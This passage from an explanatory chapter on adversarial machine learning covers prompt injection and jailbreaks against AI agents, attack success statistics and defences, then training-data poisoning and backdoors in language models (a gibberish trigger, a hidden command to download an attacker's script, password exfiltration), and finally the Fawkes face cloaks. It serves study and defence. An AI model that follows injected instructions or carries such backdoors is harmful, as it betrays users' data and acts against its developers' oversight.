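In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes u to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party writes part of d, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them open web pages, run commands or send email. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon, and the agent opens a page of reviews, where anybody can post. One review contains an instruction for AI agents to send the user's personal details to some address. The injection succeeds if the agent sends the details, even though the user didn't ask for this and may never have seen the page.

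This case fits the usual definition of an adversarial example fairly well, because the model makes a mistake that a person would not. A human assistant who read the review would not mistake it for an order from their employer. The fit is getting worse, though. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance describes the most effective real attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, which also works on people.

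Jailbreaks fit the definition less well because a jailbroken reply may contain no factual errors. Instructions for building a weapon, for example, are more dangerous if they are correct. The mistake is a breach of the developer's policy, and someone who did not know the policy might see nothing wrong with the reply.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "indirect" prompt injection for malicious instructions in third-party content and "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. Direct prompt injection is close to a jailbreak because the user is the attacker in both.

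A successful jailbreak gives the user what they wanted and harms other people, such as the victims of a piece of malware, whereas an injection harms the user. An operator can close the account of someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but closing an account after an injection would punish the victim. The victim of an injection will also cooperate with a defence. If the agent asks for approval before sending personal details to a stranger, an honest user will refuse, while a user attempting a jailbreak will approve whatever helps.

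Jailbreaks and injections also differ in how much the attacker controls. A user attempting a jailbreak writes the whole request and can revise it after each reply, which makes adaptive attacks easy. Someone who plants an injection usually controls a few sentences in one source, and often doesn't know what the user asked for or what the agent did. But those sentences reach every agent that opens the page. If an injection works on 0.2% of visits, about 20 of 10,000 visiting agents will follow it.

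People already do this outside laboratories. Job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to get a better rating from screening software, and some academic papers have included hidden requests for a favourable review. In June 2025 security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw the month before and knew of no affected customers.

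### Why instructions and data share one channel

The software around a language model joins s, u and d into a single sequence of tokens, with markers between them. Training teaches the model to give the developer's text priority over a web page. But all the tokens pass through the same layers, and nothing in the design enforces that priority.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model can't treat a web page that way, because it has to interpret the page to use it. It also can't ignore every instruction on the page, because a user might ask an agent to return a parcel by following the steps on the shop's website. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December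 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was, because language models do not separate data from instructions.

### Perturbed pictures

Many language models also accept pictures. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into features, and another layer converts these into lists of numbers like the ones that represent text tokens. The language model then processes the picture and text as one sequence.

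The mathematics described earlier also applies to image inputs. Because pixel values vary continuously, an attacker with a copy of the model can run PGD within an ordinary perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* tested this attack on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about photographs. Both lost accuracy under attack. Llama lost less, although it was less accurate on clean images, so higher accuracy on clean images did not predict greater robustness.

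Because a vision-language model replies in free text, a perturbation can make it describe the whole picture falsely, beyond giving a wrong label. Researchers have also used perturbed pictures to make open models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. An attacker without access to the target model has to rely on perturbations made on another model also working on the target, which is more likely when the target uses a publicly available image encoder.

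Legible words in a picture can also mislead a model, without any perturbation. The printed signs that misled the driving model DriveLM were prompt injections of this kind, delivered through a camera. OpenAI's image test for GPT-6 Astra covers a different case, harmful requests that combine a picture with text. Astra generally did better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test measures refusals, not resistance to altered pixels.

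### How often attacks succeed

A success rate for an attack on a language model means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The real rates rise more slowly, probably because successes cluster in certain scenarios while almost all attempts fail in others. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single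 attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Attack success rates have since fallen sharply. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which covers coding, computer use and other tools. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July, and OpenAI's come from its September system card. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

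| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

The rate on a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two columns, probably because the companies used different selections of attacks, settings or versions of the model. Comparisons are therefore safer within a column than across columns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on the external injection benchmark.

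The strength of the attacks matters as much as their number. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed about nine times as often in the earlier test as in the competition, probably because the earlier test used only strong attacks, while the competition counted every attempt.

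The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of cases (at 95% confidence). Attackers do not choose their scenarios at random, so their success rate could be higher.

Outside evaluations are less reassuring. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for disclosing this beneath a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 still did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the verdict on a model can depend on the test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested attacks on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attacks succeeded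 against models from every provider tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security vendor, gains from such findings, but long tasks are closer to what companies use agents for.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's resistance to misuse by giving it 61 malicious requests as a coding agent, ten times each, without the extra safeguards used in production. The model refused 90.3% of the time and helped with 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate security requests. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, it refused 85.71%, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. These tests measure responses to harmful requests in general, so a failure is more like an image classifier's ordinary mistake on an unaltered picture than a successful adversarial attack.

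OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack programs used for the fixed jailbreak tests in its system card had targeted earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. Its other jailbreak test is closer to robust accuracy, because an adaptive attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

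### Training, filtering and limits on agents

OpenAI trains its models against injections with a version of adversarial training in which an attack model called GPT-Red takes the place of PGD. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play and rewarded it for finding attacks. The main model then learns to resist the malicious instructions and still finish the legitimate task. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

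GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for those tests, so the tests may miss weaknesses that GPT-Red cannot find. PGD at least searches a defined region around each picture, but nobody can list every text an attacker might write. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attack model it kept out of training. Robustness can also decline from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November disclosure that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance.

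A filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which examine the numbers inside the model instead of the text. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos has looser ones for approved organisations. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers it.

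Filters also block harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered its filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Some of these errors are hard to avoid when malicious requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches all of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others blocks about ten innocent requests for every malicious one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust.

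Neither training nor filtering stops every injection, so developers also limit what a deceived agent can do. For example, an agent that compares hotels does not need access to the user's email, and if it cannot make payments, an attacker cannot trick it into sending money. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, the injection attack that often succeeded through a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. The two settings also differ in other ways, so the constraints may not explain the whole gap.

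Another limit is to require the user's approval before certain actions. OpenAI measured the effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tests, and it made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the tests for them. With the policy, the figures fell to 8.0% and 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate was already lower without the policy, and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

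OpenAI's policy is text that the model reads, so a successful injection might override it along with the user's other instructions. A check in ordinary software, such as a payment system that waits for the user to press a button, doesn't depend on the model, but the user still has to read each request before approving it. People are likely to read less carefully the more often an agent asks for approval.

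## Corrupting the training data: poisoning attacks

A poisoning attacker can influence the model's parameters θ, but only through the training data, so the attack is one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises the total loss on D and P together

Here D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and A is a number that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The developer solves the inner problem by training the model in the usual way. The attacker solves the outer problem, which requires predicting the result of that training.

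Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into class A or class B by putting its boundary halfway between the two class averages. The 99 training examples of class A average 0 and those of class B average 10, so the boundary is at 5, and the classifier puts an input of 5.4 in class B. An attacker who wants that input in class A adds one training example with the value 100 and the label A. The average of class A rises to 1 and the boundary moves to 5.5, so the classifier now puts 5.4 in class A.

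A deep network has no such formula. The attacker would have to retrain the network to find out exactly what a candidate poison does, so practical attacks rely on a guess about what training will do.

### Goals and labels

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs, as in 2008, when spam caused a filter to reject legitimate mail. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a result in which an attacker able to modify 3% of the training set lowered test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. Developers are likely to notice such a drop because they already measure test accuracy.

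A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one chosen input without changing its other answers. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, which rules out evasion, but it can send email to people whose mail is used to train the filter.

A backdoor affects every input that contains its trigger, so the attacker can reuse it indefinitely. A test set without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging from faint patterns in images to particular words, sentences and writing styles.

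Attacks also differ in whether the poison is mislabelled. The simplest targeted attack adds the target itself to the training set with a false label, and a network that fits all its training examples will memorise it. This fails if a person labels the data or checks the labels, whereas clean-label poison passes the check because its labels look correct. Pictures from the web come with captions written by the page's owner, so an attacker can post mislabelled poison there, but dataset builders often run a program that discards pictures whose captions do not fit.

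### Feature collisions

Shafahi and colleagues found a shortcut for attacks that are both targeted and clean-label. The attacker picks a target t, which the finished model should get wrong, and a base b, an ordinary picture from the class that the model should assign to t. In the example behind the paper's title, t is an aeroplane and b is a frog. The poison is

p = the x that minimises ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

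where h is the feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poison and those of the target. When it is small, the model can hardly tell the two apart. The second term is the squared distance in pixels between the poison and the base. It keeps the poison looking like a frog, so that anyone who labels it will write "frog". The constant β sets the balance. If β is too large, the poison stays so close to the base that its features never reach the target's, and if β is too small, the changes become visible.

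The attack program starts from b and alternates two steps. It moves x a small distance down the gradient of the first term, with step size λ, and calls the result x̂. It then pulls the picture back towards the base:

x = (x̂ + λβ b) / (1 + λβ)

With λβ = 0.25, a pixel that the first step moved from 0.40 to 0.50 comes back to 0.48.

A clean model would classify the poison as an aeroplane, so training on it with the label "frog" corrects an apparent mistake. If the developer trains only the last layer, the features stay fixed, and training can correct the mistake only by moving the decision boundary until the poison is on the frog side. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too, even though the attacker did not alter it.

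Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, built on a public network and trained on 900 pictures per class. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned picture. It succeeded every time, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. Limiting the change to 2 brightness levels per pixel did not change the success rate. But the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew h exactly. The last layer also had more weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit the poison without fitting the other pictures any worse.

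A single poison fails when the developer trains all the layers, because training changes the earlier layers so that the poison's features return to those of the other frogs, and the aeroplane stays among the aeroplanes. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons, each made from a different base with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, this made a network misclassify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In such small pictures, the copy was often hard to see at 30% opacity but noticeable at 50%.

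The attacker also may not know which feature extractor the developer will use, and pictures that are close together in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore computes the poison on several networks at once and scales the distances so that no network dominates.

### The older view in percentages

In the averaging classifier above, the share of poisoned examples determines the result. If class A had 9,999 clean examples instead of 99, the attacker would need 81 poisoned ones instead of one, or about 0.8% of the class. Researchers long described attacks on neural networks in percentages too. According to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), earlier work required poisoning more than 5% of the training set for a backdoor and 20% for an indiscriminate attack. One backdoor attack on a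 diffusion model required poisoning half the dataset.

The Nightshade paper argues that the size of the whole dataset matters little to someone who attacks a single concept, because few of the pictures show that concept. Many people had considered models that train on hundreds of millions of pictures safe, because poisoning even 1% of the data would take millions of pictures. The dog-and-fish experiment, however, had already used a much smaller share, with one poisoned picture among 1,801, or 0.06%.

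### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker can add items to the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could do this.

Carlini and colleagues' first method exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. The publisher of a dataset such as LAION-400M provides a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years later. By then, some of the domains have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in each of the ten datasets they studied. Older datasets had more expired domains, but even COYO-700M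 had some on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets and found no sign that anyone had already used the method.

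They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, so they chose captions that already named the label they wanted and replaced the pictures paired with them. They changed 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attack made the model give the chosen wrong label to a particular image 60% of the time. Replacing the same number of pictures made an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

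The second method applies to Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the page stays in that snapshot. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so if it reached an article five hours after starting last time, it will probably take about as long next time. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Allowing for further uncertainty, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they note that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses would keep a real attacker well below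 these figures.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training, called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, with some variation in the amount of clean text and three runs of each configuration.

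The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text has a perplexity of 50 if each token is picked at random from 50 equally likely ones. In this test, text was visibly damaged when its perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

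The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

In the averaging classifier, every clean example reduces the poison's effect. Clean documents, by contrast, almost never contain a rare trigger, so even a large number of them probably does little to counteract what the model learns about it. The team suggests that the attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poison. This fits a further experiment, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, but packing them into fewer steps made each one less effective.

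The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset at all, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

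### Whether the number holds for other attacks

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get poisoned text into the dataset by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of poisoned comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of a public data pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per random page. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comment sections. An automated program could do this, although some sites would block it.

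Getting poisoned data into a training set does not guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues poisoned models with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the share of cases in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After the model was fine-tuned on clean data to act as an assistant, its difference from an unpoisoned model shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

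In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

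| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string hidden in the text | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it could occur on a company's machines without any action by the attacker. These figures come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine fix. Imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger were less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path at the largest size.

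The two studies may disagree about size because one planted a mild preference between companies and the other planted a response to a trigger. Fine-tuning an assistant on ordinary conversations could easily weaken the preference, but it would probably do little to remove a response to a trigger that those conversations do not contain.

The figure of 250 does not apply to this harder behaviour. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. It worked on 20.0% in the matching run at the full rate, which used about 200 times as many poisoned documents. The researchers trained only one model at each of the lower rates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

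In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and the backdoor makes an agent send the user's passwords to the attacker from a certain year onward. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only at about 1,000. The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden, since most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

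For indiscriminate damage, the share still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with various rates ε of random poison and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, for example, cutting the poison rate to a quarter would cut the damage to an eighth. Someone who wants to ruin a model in general therefore has to keep up with the growth of its dataset, while someone who wants to plant a backdoor apparently does not.

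### Filtering

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defenders inspect the data and the model. However, the amount of data makes inspection difficult.

One way to filter training data is to look for feature collisions. A poisoned image of a frog has the features of an aeroplane, so most of its neighbours in feature space are aeroplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training item with its neighbours and flags the item as suspicious if its label does not fit theirs.

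Other attacks leave different traces, and no detector finds every attack. In tests reported by *RPP* (2026), a detector called spectral signatures, which looks for items with unusual features, caught 93.1% of the poison from BadNets, an early backdoor attack with mislabelled pictures. It caught only 12.1% of the poison from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The ASSET detector caught 92.1% of the Narcissus poison but only 52.9% of the poison from another clean-label attack, Sleeper Agent.

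False alarms are a bigger problem in large datasets. In the BadNets test, spectral signatures also flagged 5.6% of the clean pictures. At those rates, a search for 1,000 poisons among 400 million pictures would find 931 of them and discard about 22 million clean pictures. An attacker can also offset a filter by posting more poison. If 250 documents are enough and the filter removes 90% of the poison, posting 2,500 would leave the 250 needed.

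Poisoned text is even harder for filters to detect when it is ordinary prose. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested checks whether a whole page is well written and in English, and it let poisoned comments through at nearly the same rate as real ones.

### Robust training

Robust training is meant to limit the influence of any poison that remains in the training data. Networks usually learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task, so poisoned items soon have a low loss. Many methods rely on this, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean items have an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates them from the poisoned ones. Its method trains a model on the low-loss items to make the backdoor as strong as possible, uses that model to identify the poison, and trains a clean model on the remaining data.

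*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) instead adds a branch to the network that absorbs the backdoor during training. This reduced attack success rates to nearly 0% in most cases, but the model lost some accuracy against two attacks when more than 30% or 40% of the data was poisoned.

These tests differ greatly from conditions on the web. The paper on decoy shortcuts calls a poisoning rate of 1% extremely low, but the rate in the LAION-400M attack was 4,000 times lower. With so little poison, most low-loss items would be clean. Extra training runs are also expensive for large models. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000.

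Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's commands before it runs, as a developer might do against prompt injection. This check works whatever the trigger is, but it does not help when the model's harmful output is a false statement or a wrong picture.

### Provenance checks

A provenance check verifies where an item came from and whether it has changed since. To stop attacks through expired domains, a dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash for each picture. The hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so the downloader can discard any picture whose hash does not match. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to add hashes.

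The hash check also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A looser hash that tolerates resizing would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits if they had a day to review them, compared with 50% in five minutes. The delay would not help with changes that look correct to an editor.

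The rest of the web has no editors and no trusted earlier version to compare with. A developer could accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude most original work. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

Most of these checks are meant to detect outsiders tampering with somebody else's page. An artist who cloaks a picture before posting it owns the page, and the picture has not changed since the crawler first saw it, so its hash will match.

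## Protecting faces from recognition: Fawkes

Shan's group first used cloaks to protect faces. In January 2020 the New York Times reported that the company Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web and trained a system that could recognise millions of people without their consent. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) offered a free tool that alters people's photos before they post them. They use "the tracker" to mean whoever collects the photos and trains a recogniser on them.

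The software computes a cloak, the perturbation that an owner adds to a photo before publishing it, in much the same way as an evasion attack. But the cloaked photo goes into the training data, and the model later fails on *unaltered* photos of the same person, such as those from a street camera. An evasion attack on that camera would require the person to wear patterned glasses or a printed hat whenever they went out.

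Fawkes is a clean-label poisoning attack, because users can alter their photos but cannot label them as somebody else. Earlier clean-label attacks changed the model's output on one chosen picture. Fawkes has to change it on every future photo of the user, but the user may control nearly all the training examples labelled with their name. The threat model assumes a tracker who wants to recognise many people, since a tracker interested in one particular person could follow them instead.

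### Computing a cloak

The ideal cloak would move a photo's features as far as possible from the user's real ones. In practice, Fawkes moves them towards those of another person, called the target. The target guides the search and prevents extreme feature values, which a tracker could easily spot.

1. Fawkes takes a random set of people from a public collection of face photos and averages each person's features. For each candidate, it measures the distance from this average to the nearest of the user's photos. The candidate with the greatest such distance becomes the target.
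2. It pairs each of the user's photos, x, with a random photo of the target, x_T, and searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

   ‖h(x + δ) − h(x_T)‖ + λ · max( DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0 )

3. The user posts the cloaked photos, keeps the originals offline, and removes their name from photos that friends have posted.

Here h is a feature extractor. The first term is the one used in feature collisions. DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, compares the local patterns of brightness and contrast in two pictures and is zero when they are identical. It matches what people notice better than pixel distances do. The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the budget ρ, which is 0.007, and grows above it at a rate set by λ. The search takes 1,000 steps per photo. Each photo gets a different cloak, which makes the cloaks harder to recognise and remove.

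### How the decision boundary moves

Suppose the feature extractor produces only two numbers, so every photo is a point on a map. Alice's real photos lie near (9, 1), Bob's near (7, 5) and Carol's near (2, 2). The tracker's model gives each new photo the name of the nearest group. If the model was trained on Alice's real photos, the boundary between Alice and Bob runs halfway between their groups, and a new photo of Alice at (9, 1) gets the right name.

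Now suppose Alice cloaks her photos towards a target at (1, 9), and their features end up near (2, 8). The model learns to associate Alice with that corner. A street camera then takes an ordinary photo of her, which still lands at (9, 1). That point is 9.9 from her cloaked photos but only 4.5 from Bob's, so the model identifies her as Bob. The target does not have to be anyone the tracker knows about.

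Cloaking works only if the model includes somebody like Bob. If the only other person in the model were at (0, 9), Alice's cloaked photos would still be the nearest group and the model would recognise her. Shan and colleagues saw this effect when they reduced the number of people in a model. Protection fell from above 99% with more than six people to 68% with two.

It also means that the system returns Bob's name when Alice walks past the camera. Wenger, Shan and colleagues warn in *SoK*, a later survey of tools against facial recognition, that if someone using such a tool commits a crime, the police might arrest the person whose name the system returns.

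### The evaluation

Shan and colleagues trained four feature extractors, using two network designs on each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and WebFace. VGGFace2 has 3.14 million photos of 8,631 people, and WebFace has about 500,000 photos of roughly 10,000 people. In most tests, the tracker took one of these extractors, added a final layer and trained only that layer on a smaller collection of photos of public figures. The team measured protection as the share of the user's unaltered photos that the tracker's model misidentified.

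When the user and the tracker had the same extractor, protection was 100%. With different extractors, cloaks sometimes moved the features only slightly in the tracker's model. To fix this, the team trained the user's extractor further on adversarial examples, which made it robust to many faint changes. A cloak that can move the features of a robust extractor is more likely to work on other extractors. Cloaks made this way gave at least 95% protection for every combination of extractors, and 100% when the tracker trained a model from scratch.

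To test Fawkes on commercial services, the team used 82 photos of one co-author. They uploaded 50 as training photos and tested the services on the other 32, which were uncloaked. The table gives the share of test photos that each service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from a robust extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
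| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The results in the last column are impressive because the team had no access to the services' models, but they cover only one face. Even for that face, 32 failures out of 32 are consistent with a true recognition rate of up to about 9%.

Simple processing did not remove the cloaks. Blurring the photos reduced the model's accuracy on other people by up to 18%, while protection stayed above 98%. A tracker with a much more robust extractor than the user's cut protection to 64%. The user could restore protection to 100% by raising the DSSIM budget above 0.01, but this made the changes to the photos more visible.

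### Uncloaked photos and decoy accounts

Few people can cloak every photo of themselves, because friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of them. When more than 15% of the tracker's photos of a user were uncloaked, protection fell below 39%, because the model learned to associate the user's name with their real features as well as the false ones.

Shan and colleagues' remedy is a decoy account, which they call a Sybil account. The user opens a second account under another name and fills it with photos of somebody else or with computer-generated faces. Fawkes cloaks these photos so that their features match the user's *real* features. In the example above, the tracker would then have a few leaked photos of Alice near (9, 1) and many decoys labelled "Dana" in the same area. Its model is likely to identify a new photo of Alice as Dana.

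With one decoy photo for each of the user's cloaked photos, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the tracker's photos of the user were uncloaked. For this test, the team assumed that the user knew which extractor the tracker had. When they designed the decoys to work on four possible extractors at once, average protection stayed above 65%. The method fails if the tracker works out that both accounts belong to the same person.

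In *FoggySight* (2020), members of a community alter their own photos to protect other people, filling the list of closest matches for a protected person with wrong faces.

### Unlearnable examples

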